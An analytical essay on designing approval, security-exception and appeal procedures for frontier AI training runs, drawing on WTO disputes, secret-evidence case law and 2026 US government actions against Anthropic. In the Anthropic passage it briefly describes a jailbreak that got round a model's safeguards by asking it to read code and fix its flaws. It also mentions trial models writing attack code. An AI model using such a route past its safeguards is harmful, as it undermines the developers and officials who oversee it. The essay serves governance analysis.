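A reviewer who must justify every refusal may prefer not to decide. This happened in the European Union, which approved no genetically modified products for marketing or release between October 1998 and May 2003, according to the American Society of International Law's *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, which together had enough votes to block an approval, declared that they would hold up new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing these products.

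In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina, which together grew 80 per cent of the world's genetically modified crops, complained to the WTO about the EU's moratorium on GMOs. CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU moratorium on GMOs was illegal* reports that the European Commission replied that there had never been a ban on safe products and pointed to more than 30 that the EU had approved. No official decision contradicted the Commission's claim, because nobody had formally adopted the moratorium.

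The WTO panel found that a de facto moratorium on approvals had existed from June 1999 to August 2003. According to InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental treaties, the panel found that five member states "and/or" the Commission had prevented approvals through their actions or omissions. After three years of proceedings, the finding still did not attribute the delay to any one of them, whereas an applicant refused by letter knows who signed it.

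Annex C of the SPS Agreement requires governments to complete approval procedures "without undue delay". A WTO panel found undue delay in 24 of the 27 product applications listed by the complainants, according to WTO (2006). The panel considered whether there was a good reason for each delay as well as how long it lasted. Waiting for better legislation or more science did not justify delaying a decision indefinitely. A cautious regulator could refuse a product or attach conditions to it, but had to finish the procedure.

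The panel rejected the complainants' argument that the moratorium needed a risk assessment. It regarded the moratorium as a procedural decision to delay, so the articles on risk assessment and consistent levels of protection did not apply. Several member states had also banned particular products that the EU had already approved. Those bans did need a risk assessment, and they failed because none supported them. A government that refused a crop therefore had to produce evidence about its risks, while one that delayed its decision only had to explain the time it took. An AI agreement with strict rules on refusals and loose rules on delay would likewise let State B avoid producing evidence by delaying its decision.

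The ruling also came late. The WTO set up the panel on 29 August 2003 and circulated its report more than three years later, on 29 September 2006. By then the EU had decided ten applications since the case began and was reviewing more than 30 others. US industry groups put their exporters' losses at about $300 million a year since 1998, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*. The groups had an interest in a high figure. Whatever the true amount, WTO rulings do not normally compensate companies for past losses.

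A developer can't wait three years to learn whether a delay was "undue". It can count to 90.

### Stopping the clock

Annex C contains most of the rules an AI body would need to apply a fixed deadline. *Summary of the WTO Interim Report in EC-Biotech* (Peck, 2006) covers Annex C's duties to avoid undue delay and to communicate promptly with applicants. Officials must quickly check whether an application is complete and identify everything that is missing. They must publish the normal processing time or give applicants an estimate on request, and explain delays if asked. They may request only the information they need.

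For a training run, reviewers might have ten days to check the application against a closed list of documents. If they expected to refuse, they would tell the developer by day 60, give it two weeks to reply, and decide by day 90.

The deadline would do little to prevent delay if every question paused it. Six requests that each paused it for 20 days would turn 90 days into 210. EU merger control has a better rule, under which the Commission can suspend its deadline if a company is responsible for missing information. The Commission has 25 working days for a first review and normally another 90 for an in-depth one. An AI body could pause its deadline only while the developer is late with something on the closed list. Reviewers could ask other questions without pausing it.

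This does encourage reviewers to refuse on day 90 because they still lack information. The rules should allow such a refusal only if the reviewers asked for the missing information early enough for the developer to answer, and if they name that information and the criterion it affects.

### When the deadline passes without a decision

Under the EU's rules on public access to documents, an institution's failure to answer in time counts as a refusal, known as a deemed refusal, and the applicant can go to court. If an AI body adopted this rule, the training run would stay on hold, but the developer could appeal the day after the deadline. Silence would still give State B the denial it wants, at least until the appeal, and the developer would have no reasons to challenge. The reviewers should therefore have to file reasons within a week. If they don't, the appeal panel should decide the application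 itself.

Deemed approval means that the run may start if the deadline passes without a decision. This gives reviewers the strongest motive to finish on time and prevents State B from blocking the run by staying silent. Under EU merger control, a merger counts as approved if the Commission misses its deadline. This is tolerable for an ordinary merger because the worst result is usually higher prices or less choice.

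Deemed approval, where an application is approved automatically if reviewers miss the deadline, would be dangerous for training runs, mainly because overdue applications will not be typical. Suppose that 5 of 100 proposed runs are dangerous. Reviewers miss the deadline for 5 of the 95 safe runs and for 3 of the 5 dangerous ones, which are harder to assess. Deemed approval would then allow all eight overdue runs to start, and 3 of them, or 37.5 per cent, would be dangerous, compared with 5 per cent of all proposed runs.

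Automatic approval after a missed deadline would also reward a different kind of abuse. State A's developer could submit a deliberately confusing application and hope that the reviewers run out of time. A reviewer friendly to State A could stall to secure approval for an application that the panel would have rejected.

Defenders of deemed approval could answer that a training run takes months and the body can stop it partway through if something looks wrong. That helps if inspectors are watching. But someone may steal a partly trained model before the inspectors notice anything, and the order to stop would have to come from the same body that failed to decide in the first 90 days.

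Deemed approval might be acceptable for repeat runs, where a developer uses a method and a data centre that the body has already approved and no more computing power than before. For everything else, an overdue application could go to a new panel, drawn by lot from the same pool, with 21 days to decide on the existing file. If that panel also misses its deadline, the application should be deemed refused. By day 111, the developer would have a decision it could appeal, and no such run would start unless someone had judged it safe.

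## Denials that rest on national security or secret evidence

Many trade and investment treaties have a security exception, which lets a state depart from its other duties to protect its essential security interests. In trade, the exception covers unusual cases, because goods such as salmon or steel seldom threaten security. But approving frontier training is itself a security measure, so almost every refusal would fit an open-ended exception. State B could call State A's training run a threat and avoid its duties to treat State A equally, give written reasons and meet deadlines. Banning refusals on security grounds would be no better, because reviewers could then not refuse a model that might help someone attack a power grid.

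An AI agreement can avoid this by separating the grounds for refusal from the procedure. The published criteria can list danger to other states as a ground for refusal, which reviewers can support with evidence like any other. The agreement then needs an exception only for the rarer cases where following the procedure would itself do harm, for example by exposing a spy.

### The exception in GATT

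Article XXI of GATT has the best-known clause of this kind. Part (a) lets a member withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Part (b) lets it take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect those interests, if the action:

- relates to nuclear materials,
- relates to the arms trade or to other goods that supply a military, or
- comes in time of war "or other emergency in international relations".

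Governments disagree about how much of the clause the words "which it considers" apply to. The United States thinks they apply to all of part (b), so a government decides for itself both whether an emergency exists and what to do about it. Lawyers call such a clause self-judging. On the narrower reading, the government judges only whether its action is necessary, and a panel can check whether the case falls under one of the three headings.

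The narrower reading explains why the treaty has a list, since a list would do little to limit governments if each could decide for itself that it applies. Supporters of the American reading reply that a trade panel has neither the intelligence reports to judge a government's decisions about its own defence nor the authority to overrule them.

A security exception that leaves out the words "it considers" can lead to a different result. A 1956 friendship treaty between the United States and Nicaragua allowed measures "necessary to protect" essential security interests. In 1986, the ICJ pointed to the missing words, decided for itself whether the American trade embargo on Nicaragua was necessary, and found that it was not.

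### How WTO panels have applied the exception

In 2016, Russia restricted Ukrainian road and rail freight that crossed its territory on the way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. When Ukraine complained, Russia invoked Article XXI and argued that the WTO could not examine the matter. The panel's report in Russia–Traffic in Transit, from April 2019, was the first WTO ruling on the clause. The panel adopted the narrower reading and asked four things:

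1. Was there an emergency? The panel defined this as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political or economic disputes do not qualify.
2. Did the government act during the emergency?
3. Did it describe its security interest clearly enough to show that the interest was genuine? A government may define its own interests, but only in good faith. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more it has to explain.
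4. Could the measure plausibly protect that interest?

Russia won. Its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency, and restricting freight across the shared border was a plausible response.

The fourth step is lenient, but a government can still fail it. In 2020, another panel applied it to Saudi Arabia, which had cut relations with Qatar. The panel accepted that Saudi Arabia could stop a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, but did not accept that security had anything to do with its failure to prosecute a pirate channel that was copying the broadcaster's programmes.

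In December 2022, WTO panels rejected the national security defence in two sets of cases against the United States. The first concerned tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, which the United States had imposed on the ground that worldwide overcapacity was harming producers important to its national defence. The panels held that an emergency in international relations must be at least comparable to war in gravity, and that overcapacity was not. The second concerned a requirement that goods from Hong Kong be labelled "China", which the United States had introduced after Beijing imposed a national security law on the territory in 2020. The panel found that this situation was not grave enough either, partly because most relations between the United States and Hong Kong had continued.

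The United States appealed these rulings in January 2023. Since the Appellate Body cannot hear the appeals, the rulings are not binding. When China and Canada challenged new American tariffs in 2025, the United States again replied that WTO dispute settlement cannot review questions of national security.

If an AI panel copied the four steps of the GATT test, the last step would rule out almost no denials. Stopping a rival's most powerful model is a plausible way to protect a country from attack, while tariffs on Norwegian steel are an odd one. The first step might be too strict and reject real warnings, because states could face a danger from AI for decades without any emergency comparable to war.

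### Three ways to write the clause

An AI agreement could list every permitted departure from its procedure and apply the normal rules to everything else, however serious the danger. For example, a state could withhold the identity of an intelligence source or instructions for making a weapon. It could ask for an immediate pause of up to 30 days if someone was stealing the model during training. During an armed conflict between State A and State B, it could keep its citizens' names out of the file.

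A panel can apply a list of security grounds quickly and without discussing anyone's motives, but drafters can't foresee every threat. GATT, drafted in 1947, mentions nuclear materials but not cyberattacks. Members could add new items by a large majority, as long as the additions affected only later applications. Some recent treaties have no list. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020 lets each country take the measures it considers necessary for its essential security.

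An agreement can let a state judge its own security interests and still require it to explain a refusal. France refused Djibouti's request for a criminal investigation file under a self-judging treaty clause, which let France decide whether cooperation would harm its security or other essential interests. In 2008 the ICJ held that France still had to use this discretion in good faith, and found that it had broken the treaty by not giving reasons for its refusal.

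State B could pass a good-faith test quite easily because its motives may be mixed. The test would mostly catch contradictions. For example, a panel could reject State B's claim that its evidence about a type of training data was too sensitive to share if State B had published the same findings to promote its own developer.

The third option is to let states use the exception freely but require them to compensate the affected state or accept an equivalent loss. The trade lawyers Simon Lester and Huan Zhu proposed something similar for trade in 2019, based on the WTO's rules on safeguards. Under those rules, a government that temporarily restricts imports to protect an industry may have to compensate exporting countries or let them withdraw concessions of equal value. Under an AI agreement, State B might have to pay for State A's idle chips or accept an equally long delay for one of its own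 training runs.

The price of using the exception is hard to set. If delaying State A's run is worth $200 million to State B's developers and using the exception costs $150 million, State B gains $50 million even when it sees no danger. At $250 million, State B would use the exception only if it valued the security benefit at more than $50 million. Nobody outside State B knows how much the delay is worth, and a poor country with a genuine warning might be unable to pay. A penalty that delays State B's own runs has no effect if State B has none planned.

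The closed list seems best as the main rule, because reviewers can already refuse dangerous runs under the ordinary criteria. A good-faith test could then check whether a state was using a listed item for its proper purpose. A charge makes the most sense for a state that repeatedly uses the exception and fails to support its claims.

### How courts handle secret evidence

Sanctions law dealt with secret evidence before AI governance existed. In October 2001, a UN Security Council committee put the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets. Nobody told him what the evidence was. In 2008, the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him because he could not defend himself. It gave the EU three months to correct the fault. The EU sent him a short summary of the UN's reasons and put him back on its list.

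The court ruled for Kadi again in 2013. It held that the authorities must at least give the person the reasons, and that judges must check whether at least one reason is detailed and supported by evidence. If security prevents the authorities from showing evidence to the person, they can show it to the judges, who may order a summary for the person. If the authorities refuse to show it to the judges, the judges decide without it. Several of the allegations against Kadi were specific enough to answer, but the EU had no evidence to rebut his denials.

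By then he was already off the UN list. The Security Council had created an Ombudsperson in 2009 to examine requests for removal from its al-Qaeda list. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, discusses the case with the person and recommends whether to keep the listing. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee agrees to keep the listing or one member refers the case to the Security Council. One hostile government therefore can't maintain a listing alone in the committee, though a permanent member could still use its veto in the Council. Governments choose which secrets to share with the Ombudsperson and how much of them the person may be told.

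US courts give less access to secrets, but they can require disclosure earlier. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near a naval training area. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, objected, and in 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them. In Ralls v. CFIUS (2014), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that before the order the government should have told Ralls about the unclassified evidence and let it reply. The government could withhold the classified evidence, and the court did not review the president's judgement about the risk.

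The right depended on Ralls already owning the projects. A developer waiting for its first approval might have nothing comparable to lose. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers due process a negligible obstacle to US approval rules for AI, but advises regulators to define what "entitlement" a developer has and when it begins. US constitutional law would not bind an international body in any case, so an AI agreement should expressly give applicants the right to see the evidence.

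Britain uses security-cleared lawyers called special advocates. It introduced them in 1997 for deportation cases after the European Court of Human Rights criticised its use of secret evidence. The special advocate reads the secret evidence and argues for the affected person in a closed hearing, but after reading it normally can't discuss the case with that person without the court's permission. In 2009, Britain's highest court held that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements and contacts, must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates useful instructions. If the government won't disclose that much, it can't rely on the allegation. British courts do not require this minimum in every kind of case.

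| Model | What the affected party sees | Who sees the rest | If the state will disclose nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadi | The reasons, and as much evidence as security allows | The judges | The judges ignore evidence they have not seen |
| UN Ombudsperson | Whatever the governments with the information permit | The Ombudsperson, if governments share it | She makes her recommendation without it |
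| Ralls | The unclassified evidence | The government, and sometimes judges in private | The classified case stands unanswered |
| Special advocate | The open evidence, and in some cases an outline of the secret part | The judge and the advocate | In those cases, the government must drop the allegation |

### A secret warning about State A's run

Evidence about dangerous capabilities is usually the easier kind to share with the developer. If reviewers find a prompt that makes a trial model write working attack code, they have good reason to keep it from the public, but the developer already controls the model and needs the prompt to fix the problem. If the evidence includes instructions for making a pathogen, two or three cleared employees could read it at a secure site. The Ralls rule would be too weak here because a government could classify a test result and so withhold it from the only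 people able to correct it.

Intelligence is harder to share because it can expose its source. Suppose a source inside State A's developer tells State B that the company plans to remove the model's safeguards after training and give the model to State A's navy. If only six people attended the meeting where the plan was discussed, even a short summary might identify the source.

Under the Ralls rule, the developer would learn nothing and the refusal would stand. Under Kadi, the panel would read the report and tell the developer only that there was information about a planned military version without safeguards. The developer could then produce contracts and internal plans to show otherwise. An AI ombudsperson could speak to both sides separately, which might suit governments that refuse to appear before a panel. But the UN's procedure usually takes about six months before the committee considers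 the recommendation, so an AI version would need much shorter deadlines.

A special advocate could find errors that would not show in a summary. For example, the secret report might describe a different model, or its source might have left the company a year ago. An AI panel would need either a lawyer with engineering training or both a lawyer and an engineer, and both states would have to trust them. The agency could ask states to approve a pool of advocates from third countries before any dispute arises.

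If State B will not show the report even to the panel and an advocate, the panel should ignore the report. Even for a technology that could kill people, a rival's warnings are weak evidence when nobody can check them. Suppose again that 5 of 100 proposed runs are dangerous. State B secretly warns about 4 of those 5, and also about 38 of the 95 safe runs. Only 4 of its 42 warnings, or about 10 per cent, are correct, so refusing every run it warns about would block 38 safe runs to stop 4 dangerous ones.

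Suppose a duty to show the evidence reduces the false warnings to 4, because State B doesn't want an advocate to catch it bluffing. Half of its warnings are now correct, and the panel can take them seriously. But if State B withholds one correct warning to protect a source, a dangerous run may go ahead unless reviewers find the problem themselves. To reduce that risk, the panel could keep the run on hold for up to 30 days while State B looks for a version of the evidence it can share, or asks an ally to confirm the claim from another source.

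State B could rarely argue that it had no time for this procedure, because a run that needs prior approval has not started and the model does not yet exist. Urgency is a much stronger argument once training has begun or the public is using the model.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US government made that argument, in effect, about two models already in use. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days earlier. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Hengesbaugh had not seen the order but expected it to rest partly on this rule (*US government order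 forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models*).

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government's letter did not specify the security concern. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes the letter's general ground, which concerned technologies "essential to the national security of the United States". Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone.

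Anthropic also said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. If true, this would be a strong argument for equal treatment. But the company had an interest in making the jailbreak look minor, and officials may have had information they did not share with the company. An independent panel could have tested the claim in a few days by giving both models the same code.

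On 26 June, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a selected group of American companies and agencies, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The government withdrew the whole order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it. In the meantime, cyber defenders in allied countries had lost access to Mythos, and so had the European Union, which Anthropic had offered access only days before the order.

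The quick reversal does not prove that the original concern was false. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports that the company and the government had worked out guardrails, so the models may have become safer. There is also no clear evidence of a political motive. The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, but it also pressured a competitor in the same month.

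On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It told officials who the partners were, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch. The government reportedly cleared a broad release on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that OpenAI could hardly treat the request as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts.

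OpenAI had even less to challenge than Anthropic did, because it had agreed to a request and had no order to take to court. If State B's officials could privately ask a developer to postpone its application, the safeguards on formal refusals would not apply. An AI agreement should therefore require officials to record such requests in the register and treat them as decisions.

The June executive order on AI also sets the threshold for voluntary government testing in a classified document. The administration completed its testing framework in August but did not publish it. RUSI contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which states publicly when officials may demand information or evaluate a model. If the threshold is secret, a developer can't tell whether officials have applied it equally.

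### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Two American courts have examined a claimed security motive in more detail. Anthropic's contracts with the US Department of War barred using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The department demanded permission for all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. In early March, the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court.

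Anthropic won one of the two cases in August, when Judge Rita Lin issued her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) at the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She accepted that courts owe the government deference on security, but compared officials' claim that Anthropic might sabotage its models with what they had done. Days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to use emergency powers to make the company keep supplying its models. The day after the formal designation, a senior official wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed working with the company on Mythos.

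The measures were also much broader than the stated risk, reaching agencies with no security role and private business unrelated to the military. The government's whole technical case was a four-page memo that officials wrote after the first two measures. They warned in it that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, but the company could not access or change a model once the department had installed it. The government stopped defending the memo's claim in court. Judge Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them.

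An AI panel could make similar comparisons without seeing any secret evidence. It could ask whether State B was buying State A's models while calling them a threat, or whether its objection went further than the danger it described. But the judge also relied on American officials' own words, because they had announced their anger on social media, and a more discreet government would leave much less evidence.

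Judge Lin also found that officials should have told Anthropic their reasons and heard its reply before acting. Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake about remote access. Secrecy did not justify withholding the reasons, since the government later filed the entire record publicly. She relied on Ralls and on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, Garcia (2026), which reversed a ruling against Hesai, a Chinese technology company that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. She read that decision to require the government to disclose its unclassified evidence before such a listing unless it shows a specific need for urgency. But the same appeals court had just rejected a due-process claim by the Chinese drone maker DJI, according to McNabb (2026), *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*.

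On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the law in the D.C. case covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, even with good intentions. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any supplier that enforced contract terms the government disliked.

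The different laws explain much of the split, but the courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit found that the department had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements. It noted that officials had tolerated the company's advocacy for years and kept negotiating. Judge Lin had treated the continued negotiations as a sign that the government's fear was not genuine. Both inferences are reasonable, because a government can want a supplier's product and also worry about depending on it.

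Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit relied on Anthropic's control over training, its theoretical ability to send updates, and past model refusals that the company had since fixed. Thayer makes the best case for that approach in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He agrees that judges should review security claims, but thinks the California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

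States could manipulate a broadly worded security exception in an AI agreement. If the exception covered any training run that "could affect" another state's security, State B could satisfy it with almost no evidence, and its motive would hardly matter. Requiring "evidence that someone is stealing the model" would leave much less room for manipulation.

The courts also disagreed about urgency. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the department needed to act quickly and could hear Anthropic afterwards, while Judge Lin saw no emergency. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that she cancelled the designation before her and made a temporary injunction from March permanent. The other designation remains in force. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on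 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

The same court had refused to suspend that designation in April. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war. If State A's developer asked to start training before its appeal was over, a court would make the same comparison and probably refuse.

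## Appeals between states to an independent panel

A developer with thousands of idle chips needs a quick appeal and judges who are able to hear it. The WTO has long experience with both problems. Governments brought 644 disputes there between 1995 and March 2026, according to *WTOの紛争解決手続*, a guide from Japan's trade ministry (METI).

### A WTO complaint from start to finish

Brazil is challenging additional US duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent on its goods. The two governments held consultations on 25 September 2026 but did not settle the dispute. On 24 November, Brazil asked the Dispute Settlement Body, in which every WTO member has a seat, to set up a panel. WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that the United States objected, which blocked the panel that day. A government can block a panel this way only once. If Brazil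 asks again, the body will set up the panel unless every member at the meeting, including Brazil, opposes it.

This rule, known as negative consensus, also applies to the adoption of rulings and to retaliation. METI describes the full procedure:

1. The complaining government requests consultations in writing, naming the measure and its legal objection. The other government must reply within 10 days and start talks within 30. After 60 days without a settlement, the complainant may request a panel.
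2. The two sides choose panellists from the WTO Secretariat's proposals, usually about six names at a time. They often reject several rounds of names, and the Director-General can choose if they don't agree.
3. The panel reads written arguments, holds two hearings and shows both sides a confidential interim report. It should finish within six months, but increasingly takes longer.
4. Members adopt the report between 21 and 60 days after they receive it, unless all of them object or one side appeals. An appeal covers only points of law and should take 60 to 90 days.
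5. The losing government normally has up to 15 months to comply. The ruling usually tells it to bring the measure into line with the treaty but leaves the method open. If the two sides disagree about whether it has complied, a panel decides within 90 days.
6. If the loser still does not comply, the winner may withdraw trade concessions worth as much as the harm it suffers. It should start in the same sector, but may move to another, such as intellectual property, if that would be ineffective. Arbitrators settle disputes over the amount.

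### The same steps for a refused training run

When the international body refuses to approve a training run, the government of the state where the run was planned would bring the complaint. That government might drop the case in return for another state's help with something else, which is a weakness of any appeal between states.

The approval body would be the other party to the appeal, since its reviewers made the decision. State B could comment as a third party. Under a regime like the MIRI draft, where one foreign government's inspector can refuse a training run, State A should be able to complain against that government directly.

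Most of the early steps can be much shorter than at the WTO. State A's officials could hold consultations during the two weeks the developer already gets to respond to a planned refusal. The panel should exist as soon as State A files its appeal, and the other state should not be able to delay it even once by objecting, as the United States did against Brazil.

The ruling should also bind the body immediately. At the WTO, the two sides can postpone adoption of a ruling while they negotiate. China and Türkiye have done this with a July 2026 ruling on electric vehicles, which members will now consider on 17 December at the earliest. Governments may find the extra time useful, but the delay would harm State A's developer.

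### Disputes under the MIRI draft

Article XI of the MIRI draft lets any member state raise concerns about how the agreement works in practice. These include ambiguous situations, possible violations by another member, and misuse of the draft's rules on sabotage and military action. The other state must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.

If this doesn't resolve the concern, the complaining state can ask the Executive Council to help adjudicate. The Council may have the agency collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. Article XI sets no deadline for the Council, but Scher and colleagues hope it will decide within days, so that states wait for its decision before using force.

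A government could probably raise a refused training run as a concern about implementation, but it would struggle to win. The procedure is designed for a state that has broken the rules, and Article IV expressly lets inspectors withhold approval. If the agency had denied the run, there would be no accused state to provide an explanation. If China's inspector had refused an American run, China would help judge the complaint and could block any finding against itself.

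The possible remedies would not get a wrongly refused training run started either. After finding a violation, the Council can require more monitoring or restrictions, make a state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend measures that may include cyberattacks and airstrikes. These all reduce AI development, which makes sense in an agreement meant to stop superintelligence, but a regime that allowed frontier runs with approval would need a separate article on appeals.

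Scher and colleagues based Article XI on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention encourages states to take suitable disputes to the International Court of Justice, but Article XI does not provide for an outside court.

### How closely the panel should examine a refusal

The standard of review determines how far an appeal panel may question the original decision. In a full rehearing, the panel studies the evidence again and replaces the reviewers' judgement with its own. At the other extreme, it checks only that the reviewers acted in good faith.

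In the hormones case, Europe argued that WTO panels should accept any reasonable scientific judgement by a government. In 1998, the Appellate Body rejected both that standard and a full rehearing. The WTO's dispute rules require a panel to make an "objective assessment" of the facts, which means checking whether the evidence supports the government's findings without repeating the scientific work behind them.

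The Appellate Body went into more detail in US–Continued Suspension (2008). Europe had adopted a new hormones law in 2003, which it said rested on a proper risk assessment, but the United States and Canada kept the retaliatory duties they had imposed in 1999. The panel that heard Europe's complaint consulted scientists and largely followed the opinions it found most convincing. The Appellate Body held that this was a mistake. It said a panel should check that the science comes from a respected and qualified source, that the reasoning is objective and coherent, and that the results sufficiently support the measure, but should not decide whether the risk assessment is correct.

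In WTO law, an objective assessment works this way when a government relies on a risk assessment. An AI agreement could treat the two as separate standards and apply them to different questions.

In the detailed refusal described earlier, reviewers forecast that State A's full model would break into about 29 per cent of their test systems, above the 25 per cent limit. Suppose the developer had also tested its three trial models on its own systems, where they succeeded 3, 7 and 11 per cent of the time. If that trend continued, the full model would break into about 17 per cent of them.

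In a full rehearing, a panel that considered both sets of tests equally good might average the forecasts to get about 23 per cent, which would allow the run to go ahead. A panel making an objective assessment would uphold the refusal if the reviewers had explained that the developer's test systems were unusually well defended, but overturn it if they had ignored the developer's results. A panel that checked only for respectable science and coherent reasoning would probably uphold the refusal in both cases, because extrapolating from trial models is a respectable method.

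Even this lenient check would catch some political denials. Suppose the reviewers' central estimate had been only 23 per cent, within a range of 16 to 30, and they refused the run because 30 was over the limit. If they had judged State C's run by its central estimate instead, their reasoning would be incoherent.

| What the reviewers did | Full rehearing | Objective assessment of the facts | Respectable science and coherent reasoning |
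|---|---|---|---|
| Explained why they rejected the developer's tests | Refusal probably falls | Refusal stands | Refusal stands |
| Ignored the developer's tests | Refusal probably falls | Refusal falls | Refusal probably stands |
| Used their highest estimate for State A and their central one for State C | Depends on the panel's own forecast | Refusal falls | Refusal falls |
| Cited only "the current security environment" | Depends on the panel's own forecast | Refusal falls | Refusal falls |

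State A's developer would often prefer a full rehearing, but a rehearing can release dangerous runs even when the panel is usually right. Suppose reviewers have refused 20 runs, of which 15 are dangerous and 5 are safe. An appeal panel that errs 10 per cent of the time, independently of the reviewers, would on average release 4.5 of the safe runs and 1.5 of the dangerous ones, so a quarter of the runs it released would be dangerous.

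The lenient check is therefore probably best for forecasts and other scientific judgements. The panel can look more closely at ordinary facts, such as whether the developer's tests were in the file or what the reviewers demanded from State C. It should rehear the whole application only if the reviewers never gave proper reasons.

Governments may find it hard to agree on how closely the panel should review decisions. *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* (Hart and Murrill, 2021) reports that Congress told US trade negotiators in 2002 to seek more deference to American agencies' fact-finding. WTO members also failed to agree on a standard of review in reform talks in 2024. A state with many AI training applications would probably want close review, while one that mainly feared other states' models would want the panel to defer to the original reviewers.

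### How the United States disabled the Appellate Body

The WTO's Appellate Body has seven seats, and three members hear each case. Members serve four-year terms and can be reappointed once. A single government can't block the creation of a panel or the adoption of its report, because blocking either requires consensus. But appointing an Appellate Body member also requires consensus, so a single government can keep a seat empty.

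The United States began to use this power before Donald Trump became president. According to Hart and Murrill, the Obama administration declined to support a second term for the American member, Jennifer Hillman, in 2011. In 2016 it blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang, objecting to "abstract discussions" in his opinions, although WTO members later filled his seat. The Trump administration then blocked every appointment as terms ended. From 11 December 2019, the Appellate Body had fewer than three members. The last remaining member left in 2020, and the Biden administration continued the block.

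American officials complained that the Appellate Body's judges missed their 90-day deadline, treated earlier rulings as precedents and created obligations that governments had never accepted. Some other members shared these concerns. The body's defenders blamed vague treaties and a lack of resources. In November 2026, Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, presented the proposal to fill the body's seats for the 102nd time, and the United States refused again.

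A government that loses before a panel can now appeal to a court with no judges. Members cannot adopt the panel's report until the appeal is over, so the loser has no duty to comply. Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void. Third World Network reports that the United States made such an appeal after a panel upheld Chinese claims against tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act.

The exact number of these appeals is uncertain. METI's *Developments around the WTO Appellate Body* counts 26 by the end of March 2025, two of which the parties later resolved. Another seven cases were already waiting when the Appellate Body stopped work. In September 2026, the WTO's director of legal affairs counted 25, including four from the previous year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). The two sources may have counted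 settled or related cases differently.

Governments have also brought fewer cases. They requested consultations 105 times in 2015–2019 and 38 times in 2020–2024. The pandemic may explain part of the fall, but governments also have less reason to bring a case if the loser can ignore the ruling.

### The interim arrangement

In April 2020, the European Union and other WTO members set up a substitute called the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Participants agree to send appeals in their disputes with one another to arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten. When Cambodia joined in September 2026, the MPIA covered 62 of the WTO's 166 members and 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. China, Japan, Brazil and Britain take part, but the United States, India and Indonesia are not on the list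 in Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026).

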